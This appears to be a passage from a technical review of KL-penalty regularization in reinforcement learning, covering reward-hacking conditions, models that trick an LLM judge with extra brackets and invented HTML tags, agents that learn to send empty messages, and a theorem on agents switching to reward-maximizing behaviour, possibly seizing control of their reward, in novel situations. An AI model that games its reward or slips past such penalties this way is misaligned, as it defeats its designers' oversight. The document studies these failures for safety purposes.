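λ < (J_O − J_F)/D_O

The oracle beats the hacking policy if J_O − λD_O > J_H − λD_H, or λ(D_H − D_O) > J_H − J_O. When the hack lies further from the reference than the oracle does, this gives

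λ > (J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O)

When the hack is closer to the reference than the oracle is and earns at least as much proxy reward, no positive penalty weight λ makes the oracle score higher than the hack, because increasing λ lowers the oracle's score more than the hack's.

Usually the hack earns the most proxy reward and the frozen policy the least. Both conditions can then hold only if

(J_O − J_F)/D_O > (J_H − J_F)/D_H

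So the oracle has to gain more proxy reward per unit of divergence than the hack does. Suppose the oracle gains 20 points over the frozen policy at a divergence of 4, and the hack gains 90 points at a divergence of 10. The oracle gains 5 points per unit and the hack gains 9, so no λ works, even though the hack is farther from the reference. If the hack's divergence were 20, its gain per unit would fall to 4.5, and any λ between about 4.4 and 5 would work.

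Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test with ten random seeds in each world. They used somewhat random policies, which either chose actions in proportion to the exponential of their estimated value (softmax) or chose the best action but moved at random 5% of the time. They measured divergences between occupancy measures, which they estimated from 1,000 runs of each policy. The table gives the share of seeds in which some λ works.

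| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random moves, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random moves, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

At least one value of λ worked in 42 of the 160 cases. None worked in Rocks and Diamonds, probably because a rock gives ten times as much reward as a diamond once the agent has flipped the switch. The hack gains less in Absent Supervisor, where the shortcut saves only a few steps. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to other tasks, since just changing how the policies randomize moved Box Moving from 0% to 60% and Absent Supervisor from 100% to 40%.

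The test compares three finished policies and trains none of them with the penalty. Exact optimization would consider every possible policy, including mixtures of frozen and hacking behaviour. Adding candidates can't make the oracle come first more often, so, apart from measurement error, these percentages are upper limits on how often exact optimization would produce the oracle. But a designer doesn't need exactly the oracle, and the best policy at some λ might be a fourth one that is nearly as good. The zeros in the table therefore don't show that penalized training would be useless in these worlds.

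Choosing λ would also be harder in practice than in the test, where each seed could have its own value. Finding the range that works requires the oracle's return and divergence, which a designer doesn't have when the true reward is unobserved. Opryshko and colleagues use the result to argue for their own method, which screens the agent's training data and needs no penalty.

### Reasoning models trained without the penalty

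Some developers of language models have responded to this trade-off by removing the penalty, mainly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a program checks the model's work, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. When Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared training algorithms in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they followed two earlier methods, DAPO and Oat-Zero, and left out the KL term to avoid constraining what the model could learn. According to Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also dropped it, while those of Kimi K2 kept it to stabilize training.

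The choice makes sense if the checker is reliable, because a penalty slows training and helps little when the proxy reward is close to the true one. But the choice is dangerous if the checker can be fooled, as experiments by Ackermann and colleagues show. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In some runs, a program checked the answers. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model acted as judge, scoring each response from 1 to 5 after being given the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the trained models answered correctly. Gradient regularization, in the last row, is their alternative to the KL penalty and uses no reference.

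| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's performance by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, training took the larger model from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and to 55.5% with the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues saw models insert extra brackets and invented HTML tags that led the judge to give high scores. They didn't tune λ for these experiments, so a better value might have helped the KL runs. They ran three seeds for the smaller model.

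Even the program was a slightly flawed proxy. It gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for correct formatting, and without regularization the smaller model focused too much on formatting. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without regularization on a harder set of problems, its accuracy on the most difficult fifth of the questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000. These failures are mild compared with those under the judge, but they happened on tasks that developers regard as safe for training without a reference.

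Many tasks without a ready reference also lack a reliable checker. If a judge has to evaluate a research plan or a long informal proof, the task belongs in the right-hand half of the table, where dropping the penalty did the most harm.

### How far training moves from the base model

Removing the penalty also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the unusual solution, because in these methods the model learns from answers it produces itself. If it tries each problem eight times per pass, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues, it will find a solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 about once every 1,250 passes, and it will never find the five-move solution to the puzzle.

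Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning enables a model to do things that the base model, the model before this training, cannot. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, but with k in the hundreds it shows which problems a model can solve at all in a realistic number of tries.

The trained models were better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and in several model families. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell.

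Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had answered 25 of these problems from GSM8K, and on 24 of them it had reasoned correctly at least once. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because it is hard to write code that passes every test by luck. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although they checked this on only two competition problems.

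If the base model can solve a problem about once in 256 tries, solving it every time requires a KL divergence from the base model of around ln(256), or 5.5 nats. Yue and colleagues found that the trained models' accuracy on one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256 for all six algorithms they tried. So these models still had a lot to gain within a few nats of the base model. For such tasks, the reference is competent enough for regularization, and designers can't justify dropping the penalty by saying that all the good behaviour is too far away.

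A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't necessarily preserve the variety of its answers. When Yue and colleagues added a small one, with λ = 0.001, single-attempt accuracy was about the same but pass@128 was much lower. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is an average over the trained policy's own outputs, so it rises sharply when the policy starts to favour answers that are rare under the reference, but very little when it stops giving common ones. If a policy drops answers that make up half of the reference's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the KL is only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. This explains why the penalty may fail to protect variety, but not why variety should fall further with the penalty than without it.

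Others dispute that training stays within the base model's reach. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the reasoning boundaries of language models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, meaning training in a planned order of difficulty, can take a model beyond its base model's reach. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result, and most of their models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. OpenAI's models have since proved conjectures that no person had proved, but their base models might have found the same proofs in enough attempts.

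Part of the dispute is about which answers count as beyond a model's reach. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so strictly speaking none is beyond reach. In practice, the dispute is about whether training can make an answer common when the base model wouldn't produce it in any feasible number of tries.

The puzzle shows how both sides could be right. An agent rewarded only for the complete solution would need about 10²⁰ attempts to find it once. If a teacher instead rewards the first decisive move until the agent has learned it, then the second, and so on, each move takes about 10,000 attempts to discover, or 50,000 in all. Training in stages can therefore reach behaviour that the base model would never show, while training on final answers alone mostly makes existing successes more frequent. But the teacher has to know which intermediate steps to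 reward, and nobody may know that for an unsolved problem.

Yue and colleagues did find one reliable way to go further, which was to train the base model on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The resulting model was clearly ahead of the base model at every k. This training, called distillation, effectively replaces a weak reference with a more competent one. It also passes on any bad behaviour in the stronger model's solutions, so the designers have to trust that model.

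### References that move

An agent that learned the puzzle in five stages would end up 46 nats from where it started, and a penalty for leaving the original reference would work against every stage. To avoid this, designers can replace the reference with a copy of the current policy after a fixed number of training steps, so the penalty starts again from zero. Ackermann and colleagues call this a reference reset and credit the version they build on to *ProRL*. The designers of *ProRL* reset the reference when the reward stopped rising, because the penalty had grown large enough to overwhelm the reward.

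In theory, resets are just a slow way of weakening the penalty. If each stage runs until it reaches the best policy for its objective, the first two stages give

π₁ ∝ π_ref · e^(R̃/λ)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · e^(R̃/λ) = π_ref · e^(2R̃/λ)

and after k stages the exponent is kR̃/λ. A single run with weight λ/k from the original reference would give the same policy. As k grows, the penalty fades to nothing.

The earlier example of a test that the reference passes only by cheating, once in a million attempts, shows how fast this can happen. After one stage with λ = 0.1, the policy cheats 2.2% of the time. After a second stage with the same λ, it cheats 99.8% of the time, the same rate as after a single run with λ = 0.05. The first stage moves the policy 0.2 nats from the original reference, and the second moves it 3.8 nats from the first stage's policy. Yet the final policy is 13.8 nats from the original reference,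 because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. A designer who checks only the divergence within each stage would greatly underestimate the total divergence.

Resets can do better in practice than the theory predicts. Ackermann and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one in place of the true reward. One run used λ = 0.06 without resets, and the other used λ = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps. According to the formula, the two should reach the same proxy reward after about five stages. After 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets.

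They also measured how often the larger reward model scored each trained model's summary higher than a fixed comparison summary. GRPO is the underlying training algorithm, and they tuned λ for both versions.

| Model | GRPO with fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

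The advantage disappeared for the model that was already doing best. It was also absent in a second task, general instruction following, where resets changed the win rate from 16.9% to 17.4% for the smallest model, from 27.6% to 27.1% for the middle one, and from 52.8% to 49.2% for the largest.

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a weaker penalty alone could explain the gains on summaries. Lower fixed values of λ didn't match the resets. Gradually lowering λ while keeping the original reference helped, but not as much. They attribute the rest of the gain to training that continues after the reward levels off in each stage. This training settles into flatter regions, where small changes to the model barely affect its reward. They found that the proxy was more accurate in these regions, which is where the next stage starts. Longer stages worked better, which fits this explanation, but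 took more computation.

If they are right, resets help because of how training searches for a policy, which has little to do with trust in the reference. A reset copies whatever policy training on the proxy reward has just produced. That policy may be more competent than the last reference, but it isn't yet trusted.

Some of the original guarantee can survive, under demanding conditions. By Theorem 5.1, each stage still produces a policy no worse than that stage's reference, provided that the proxy correlates with the true reward under that reference and λ is large enough. If both conditions hold at every stage, true reward never falls from one stage to the next. But a good correlation under the first reference doesn't imply one under the second. The designers would need fresh ratings of each new policy's behaviour before making it the reference, and for a task that is new to everyone, those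 ratings get harder to produce as the policy improves.

Limits on rare events survive less well. A quantilizer with f = 1% makes no event more than 100 times as likely as under its own reference. After three stages, an event can be up to a million times as likely as under the original reference, so a one-in-a-million disaster can become certain. To restore the limit, someone would have to show at each stage that the new reference is as safe as the old one.

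The flatness argument also suggests a method that needs no reference. Gradient regularization, the last row of the GSM8K table, penalizes the squared size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the expected proxy reward responds to small changes in the model. Ackermann and colleagues reason that if the true reward varies smoothly, a jump in the proxy reward after a slight change to an answer must be an error in the proxy. Their proof covers continuous actions with random noise, not a language model's choice of words, but the method beat the KL penalty in all of their GSM8K comparisons. It also did so at all three model sizes in the instruction-following task, by 6 points for the largest model.

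They acknowledge that the method could lead a policy into a broad region where the proxy is consistently wrong. The traffic hack may be an example, since stopping the cars at a slightly different point on the ramp would presumably raise average speed just as well. Without a reference, the trained policy also isn't guaranteed to match any baseline.

Iterated amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is meant to make each new reference more competent while keeping it trusted. It begins with a person the designers trust and a model trained to imitate that person. The person then answers harder questions by splitting them into smaller ones and giving these to copies of the model. A new model is trained to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together, and the process repeats with the new model as the assistant. Each model in the series could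 serve as a reference policy. Its added competence would come from the copies' help, so designers wouldn't have to rely on the proxy reward that the reference is supposed to guard against.

How well this works depends partly on whether hard tasks can be split up. If someone can judge each decisive move of the puzzle separately, a team of modest solvers might find all five, and the next model would learn to make them often. If the moves make sense only together, splitting the problem doesn't help. Errors can also accumulate. Suppose each copy gets its small question wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. An answer that depends on 100 copies will contain at least one mistake 63% of the time, and the next model will learn to imitate any mistakes the person doesn't catch. Every later reference therefore depends on how faithfully the first model imitates the person.

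## Using an imitation of a trusted demonstrator as the reference

Designers may trust a person to do a task but be unable to use that person as the reference policy. A divergence penalty needs the probability that the reference gives to each action in each state, and people can't supply these for the millions of states that training visits. Designers can instead record what the person does, train a model to predict it (behavioural cloning), and use that model as π_ref. The base models behind chatbots are imitators in a loose sense, since they predict text that people wrote, though nobody vetted most of the writers.

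### What training the imitator controls

Let τ be the demonstrator's policy and β the imitator. The designers want π to be close to τ, but the penalty can only keep it close to β. The two divergences are related by

KL(π ‖ τ) = KL(π ‖ β) + E_π[ ln(β/τ) ]

The last term is the imitation gap. It measures how much the imitator overrates the agent's actions, averaged over what the agent actually does.

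Training the imitator doesn't limit this gap. Behavioural cloning trains it to give high probability to the recorded actions, which amounts to minimizing KL(τ ‖ β), an average over the demonstrator's actions. If the demonstrator never deletes a user's files, giving deletion a small probability barely increases the imitator's training loss.

Suppose the demonstrator deletes files once in a billion tasks, and the designers have recorded 10,000 tasks without a deletion. This evidence alone doesn't show that deletions are much rarer than 1 in 10,000, so a careful imitator gives them that probability. KL(τ ‖ β) is then only 0.0001 nats, which looks like an excellent imitation. But a policy that deletes files on every task is 9.2 nats from the imitator and 20.7 nats from the demonstrator. The imitation gap is the 11.5-nat difference. Similarly, a quantilizer with f = 1% could delete files in up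 to 1% of tasks if it is based on the imitator, but in at most one in ten million if it is based on the demonstrator.

The gap can also be negative, if the agent mostly takes actions to which the imitator assigns less probability than the demonstrator does. The penalty is then stricter than one based on the demonstrator would be. But training on a proxy reward favours actions that get a high reward with little divergence from the imitator, so it tends to favour those to which the imitator assigns too much probability.

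Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove an extreme case in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Proposition 1). They show that KL(π ‖ β) and KL(τ ‖ β) can both be below any positive number ε while KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite. Their proof uses one action that the demonstrator never takes and that the imitator and the agent both take with probability ε/2. With ε = 0.01, they take it once in 200 times. The agent is then 0 nats from the imitator, and KL(τ ‖ β) is 0.005 nats, but KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite because the agent sometimes does what the demonstrator never does. This can happen because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which is also why reference resets were deceptive.

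The infinity makes this example sound worse than it is, since the agent takes the action only once in 200 times. The harm grows when the agent is allowed to diverge from the imitator. An imitator with a KL(τ ‖ β) of 0.01 nats can give almost 1% probability to something the demonstrator never does, and an agent allowed 4.6 nats of divergence from that imitator can do it every time.

### Why more recordings may not help in a new situation

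More recordings help in familiar situations, but slowly. Recording ten times as many tasks without a deletion would cut the imitator's probability of deletion to a tenth and add 2.3 nats to the penalty for always deleting. In a new situation, more recordings may not help at all, as Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues shows for an idealized imitator.

The theorem measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. For an event E, K(E) is the length of the shortest program that determines whether E has happened. These lengths depend on the programming language, but changing the language alters them by at most a fixed amount.

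The idealized imitator begins with every program that could predict the demonstrator. A program of ℓ bits gets an initial weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler programs count for more. The imitator then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which favours programs that predicted the recorded actions well. It predicts the next action with a weighted average of the programs' predictions. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

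Suppose the demonstrator is a customer-support worker, and the company's payment system has never failed during the recordings. Let ν be a program that predicts the worker well. Because the imitator considers every program, it also considers a variant, ν′, which matches ν until the payment system fails and from then on maximizes the proxy reward. The variant is longer than ν by at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · β(h)) + d bits

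Here K(U) is the complexity of the reward function, which is low if the agent just adds up its rewards, and K(E) is the complexity of the event "the payment system has failed". The constant d covers the code that searches for a good policy and switches to it. The search also needs a stopping point, which it computes from v · β(h), where v is a target value slightly below the maximum and β(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the whole history so far. Cohen and colleagues point out that adjusting v can make this product a simple number, though this may reduce the reward.

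The initial weight of ν′ is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν. The recordings can't change this ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until the payment system fails. Every other program that the imitator considers has a variant of the same kind. So when the payment system fails for the first time, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight lies on programs that now maximize reward. The imitator gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it, which means

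KL(π ‖ β) ≤ Δ · ln 2 nats

(Cohen and colleagues state a looser bound, Δ/log 2, but their proof gives this one.) The bound doesn't depend on the number of recordings or on how long the agent maximizes reward afterwards. It also holds if the worker would never behave this way. Until the payment system fails, the agent can copy the imitator exactly without using any of its allowed divergence.

If the extra rule takes 30 bits, the imitator keeps about a billionth of its weight on it, and the switch requires at most 21 nats. A realistic rule would probably be longer. Cohen and colleagues call d small, comparable to the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. But at 8 bits per character, even 100 characters of code take 800 bits, or about 555 nats, far more than the 10 or 20 nats in their experiment. The switch may require less than the bound, so the theorem doesn't establish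 whether a budget of 20 nats would permit it. The theorem is more worrying for an agent that runs for a long time with a fixed budget per step. At 0.001 nats per step, the total reaches 555 nats after 555,000 steps.

The theorem also doesn't directly address harm. It shows that a policy close to the imitator can earn nearly the maximum proxy reward. Switching to the highest-scoring behaviour is dangerous only if that behaviour is harmful. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with cases where it is, for instance because the surest way to earn maximal reward is to take control of the process that assigns it.

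### New situations don't run out

More experience raises K(E), and with it the penalty for switching, but only extremely slowly. As simple events occur, the events still new to the imitator become more complex. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The proof uses the arrival of time step T as the event that has never happened before. The complexity of this event is about K(T), which is low for some very large numbers. For example, there is a power of two between any number t and its double, and specifying it by its exponent takes roughly log₂(log₂ t) bits plus a constant. The logarithmic part is about 4.3 bits at a million steps and 5.3 bits at a trillion. That millionfold increase in experience makes the next such event about one bit more complex, which adds only 0.7 nats to the bound on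 the penalty for switching.

Real imitators differ from this ideal in ways that could weaken the result. A neural network of fixed size can't consider every program or search without limit for the best policy. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but treat it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They expect that better predictors could develop the same problem. They cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. They also point out that self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions, despite enormous datasets.

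### Whether another divergence would help

Total variation distance, a common way to compare distributions, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues shows that limiting this distance is a poor safeguard. If an agent maximizes reward within such a limit, the only actions that become more likely than under the reference are those that maximize expected reward. This is true even if the reference is the trusted demonstrator.

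Total variation distance doesn't depend on how rare an action was under the reference policy. If a less rewarding action had gained probability, the agent could move some of that gain to the most rewarding course of action and earn more without increasing the distance. With a limit of 5%, it can copy the demonstrator 95% of the time and use the best hack it knows the other 5%, even if the demonstrator would never use that hack.

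A policy with finite KL divergence from the demonstrator never does anything that the demonstrator never does. But this protection disappears when an open-minded imitator replaces the demonstrator, because such an imitator assigns nonzero probability to almost everything.

χ² divergence makes the switch in Theorem 1 much more expensive. By the same argument, its χ² can be as high as 2^Δ − 1, about a billion for the 30-bit rule that costs at most 21 nats under KL. A χ² penalty might therefore prevent a switch that a KL penalty allows. But this limit doesn't depend on the number of recordings either, so collecting more of them still wouldn't guarantee better protection in a new situation.

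### A teacher that learns to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write the teacher's side of a conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's side and also served as the reference policy. A smaller model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words). In ordinary conversation, a happy student is plausibly a sign of good teaching, but no designer would want this reward maximized.

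They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. It was either too weak to matter once the agent had found a high-reward strategy, or so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then built a policy network that cannot exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation. They did three training runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, but discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward.

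The 20-nat agents learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the scoring model rated as neutral, worth 0.5 each. The agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the 256 tokens. They used most of their KL budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more empty turns, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The 10-nat agents had too small a budget to change the spacing and didn't always get empty replies, but they used nearly all their budget to move toward the same behavior.

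Cohen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy with less optimization.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral over 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agents over 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

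Cohen and colleagues also doubled the conversation to 512 tokens without raising the total KL budget. This halved the average divergence from Mixtral per token, yet the share of empty turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. Silence adds to the KL divergence mostly at the start, so a longer conversation gives the agents more time to benefit from it. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence, not the average per token.

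They also argue that the agents had moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does about once in 22,000 times. They find it implausible that a real teacher would repeatedly say nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 conversations. If they are right, the 10-nat agents were more than 10 nats from the source of the training data, and the imitation gap was positive. This is a judgement, since nobody measured how often teachers fall silent. Web text might also contain badly formatted transcripts with blank turns, in which case Mixtral would be accurately imitating a source that nobody should have trusted.

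The experiment supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues say it doesn't confirm their claim that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple. Silence is a simple policy, but not because it maximizes this reward. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, although it was trained toward the same objective. Because they used one imitator with a fixed amount of training, the experiment can't show whether more data would have increased the penalty for silence. They consider present systems too weak to show the full failure the theorem describes, and the failure they found was bad but not catastrophic.

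LessWrong readers discussing the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes to a picture make a classifier mislabel it. One suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, for example to a summary of the conversation as well as to each token, because a lesson in which nobody speaks would look strange in summary. This would add little with the same imitator, because the KL between summaries can never exceed the KL between full conversations. A separate model trained on summaries could help if it were better at recognizing a strange lesson.

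### Mistakes that build up

Imitators can also compound their mistakes, because the recordings mostly show situations that the demonstrator's own choices led to. After a mistake, the imitator may be in a situation the demonstrator would have avoided, with few examples to guide it, which makes another mistake more likely. An imitator that errs on 1% of steps and always recovers makes 0.8 mistakes on average in 80 steps. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it gets an average of about 25 of the 80 steps wrong, or about 81 of 160 if the task is twice as long.

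Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained an imitator on 30 minutes of recorded driving. It chose the recorded action in 97% to 99% of recorded situations. In simulated drives of 80 steps, it reached the goal 73% of the time when controlling the kind of car it had learned from. Replaying the recorded actions reached the goal only 78% of the time, because the simulator allows only a limited set of steering and acceleration values. If every mistake had made a drive fail, an error rate of 1% to 3% per step would have left only 9% to 45% of drives able to reach the goal, so the imitator evidently recovered from most of its errors.

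On other cars, chosen at random, the imitator reached the goal in 51% of drives, left the road in 16% and collided in 10%. Accumulated mistakes can't explain all of this drop, since the cars and the quality of their recordings also differed. But the drop shows why designers can't assume an imitator is as trustworthy as its demonstrator. An occupancy penalty based on this imitator would treat crashes as a normal part of driving. A penalty on actions would avoid that problem, but the imitator would have to make sensible predictions in every situation the agent reaches.

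### Overconfidence away from the recordings

An imitator's predictions in unfamiliar situations can be wrong and very confident. Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied this in simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022). An imitator for such a robot usually predicts a bell curve over possible actions, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. σ₀ should grow away from the demonstrations, because the imitator has no evidence there about what the demonstrator would do. In their tests with neural networks, σ₀ collapsed towards zero instead.

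This matters because the KL penalty contains the term

(μ_π − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

where μ_π is the mean of the agent's own bell curve. If the two means differ by 0.1, the term is 0.5 nats at σ₀ = 0.1 and 50 nats at σ₀ = 0.01. The penalty is therefore strongest where the imitator's guess has the least support, and it pulls the agent towards whatever that guess happens to be. To confirm the effect, Rudner and colleagues fixed the imitator's mean predictions at a level that achieved 60% of the best possible performance and varied only its spread. As the spread shrank, the penalty and the training updates grew enormously, and training became unstable or stopped improving.

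In a harder test, a simulated five-fingered hand had to open a door after 25 demonstrations. All the imitators used the same mean predictions, which opened the door about 80% of the time, and differed only in their estimates of uncertainty. With estimates from neural networks, including groups of networks, the trained agents were supposed to improve on the imitator but succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. Setting a minimum uncertainty didn't solve the problem. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, the agents succeeded nearly every time.

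The Gaussian process works well for robots with a correct reward, because its large uncertainty away from the demonstrations weakens the penalty there and lets the agent explore. With a flawed reward, the agent may also find a hack there, and the weak penalty would do little to stop it. The overconfident network does restrain the agent in unfamiliar situations, but it pulls the agent towards arbitrary actions. Designers need an imitator that detects unfamiliar situations and still restrains the agent there. Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator for this purpose.

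### Human imitation in Diplomacy

Despite these faults, imitations of people have worked well as references in several settings. One is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe but need each other's support to make progress. In the version without messages, players cooperate only through their moves. An agent that trains against copies of itself can develop conventions that no human shares. DORA, an earlier agent trained this way, was superhuman in a two-player version but played the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

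*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a way to combine strength with human conventions by adding a KL penalty towards an imitation of human players to the agent's search for good moves. At λ = 0.1, the resulting agent predicted human moves as accurately as the imitator did and scored much higher against it.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the penalty to training. Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one artificial player and six people, who didn't know which player was the machine. The two versions ranked first and third among the 43 players with at least five games, with average scores of 27% and 26%. Seven equally skilled players would each average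 about 14%. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd.

In a separate comparison among AI players, the two versions scored 28% and 29%. An agent that started from human imitation but trained without a penalty scored 15%. Its play became less human during training, so starting near a good reference was not enough to keep it there.

It is less clear how much of the success comes from the penalty itself. A third agent, which trained against imitations of people but had no penalty on its own moves, scored 18% among artificial players and 23% in the tournament. The tournament scores have margins of about 4 points, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim a clear difference there between this agent and Diplodocus, or between Diplodocus and the best humans. Diplodocus also chose most of its final moves with a very small λ of 0.0001, after working out how more human-like players would respond. Part of the benefit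 thus came from knowing how people play, which helps even an agent that doesn't play exactly like them.

### Driving and three small control tasks

Cornelisse and Vinitsky used their imperfect imitator of human driving as the reference for agents that learned by driving alongside copies of themselves. The agents earned one point for reaching a goal and nothing for staying on the road or keeping a safe distance. Without a penalty for departing from the reference, they could do well with each other while driving unlike people. A small penalty (λ = 0.06) cut their average deviation from recorded human paths by about 60% and lowered the share of goals they reached by about one percentage point.

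The penalty reduced collisions most when the agents drove among recorded human traffic. In 10,000 unfamiliar scenes with such traffic, agents trained with the penalty collided in 14.7% of drives and reached 76.3% of their goals, while agents trained without it collided in 27.3% and reached 67.4%. The imitator collided about as often as the agents trained with the penalty, but reached only 44% of its goals. These collision rates are high partly because recorded cars can't react to the agent.

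The agents also improved on bad examples in the reference. Replaying the recorded actions took the car off the road more than 12% of the time, while the penalized agents left the road in only 2% to 4% of drives. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest that a reference doesn't have to be nearly perfect if the reward can correct some of its weaknesses. The reward can correct driving off the road because a car that does so fails to reach its goal, but it would not correct a bad habit that helps the car arrive.

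The driving experiments used the penalty KL(β ‖ π), the reverse of the usual direction. It averages over what the imitator does, so it mainly penalizes an agent for abandoning human behaviour and only slightly for adding new behaviour. An agent that copies the imitator 95% of the time and otherwise does something the imitator would never do has a penalty of at most about 0.05 nats. The driving results are good evidence that a human reference can make agents easier to drive alongside, but they don't test whether the usual penalty prevents rare disasters.

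*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares quantilizers with plain imitation in three simple tasks. To make the quantilizers, Carey ranked human demonstrations by proxy reward and trained an imitator only on the top fraction. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot is meant to hop forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In another, a car is meant to climb out of a valley to a finishing line, but the proxy rewards it for being to the right. The third is a pinball game in which a player can collect points by trapping the ball between bumpers, which the designers don't want.

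The quantilizers achieved higher true reward than agents trained on the proxy in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only when they used the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where they had a theoretical guarantee. So most of the protection came from copying people, and selecting by proxy reward often added nothing. Carey also notes that a trained network only approximates the theoretical quantilizer, so its cap on probabilities is no more exact than the imitation.

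### What new tasks lack

In all of these settings, people could already do the task, and the recordings covered most of what the agents would encounter. The driving agents trained on 200 scenes and were tested on 10,000 others, but all the scenes came from the same dataset, and performance fell by only about 1% to 8%. In Diplomacy, a position may be new, but the map and rules stay the same. Behaving like a person was also part of doing well in Diplomacy and driving, because the agent had to cooperate with people or share the road with them. An agent looking for a new proof doesn't have to do either, so it gets no such advantage from behaving like a mathematician.

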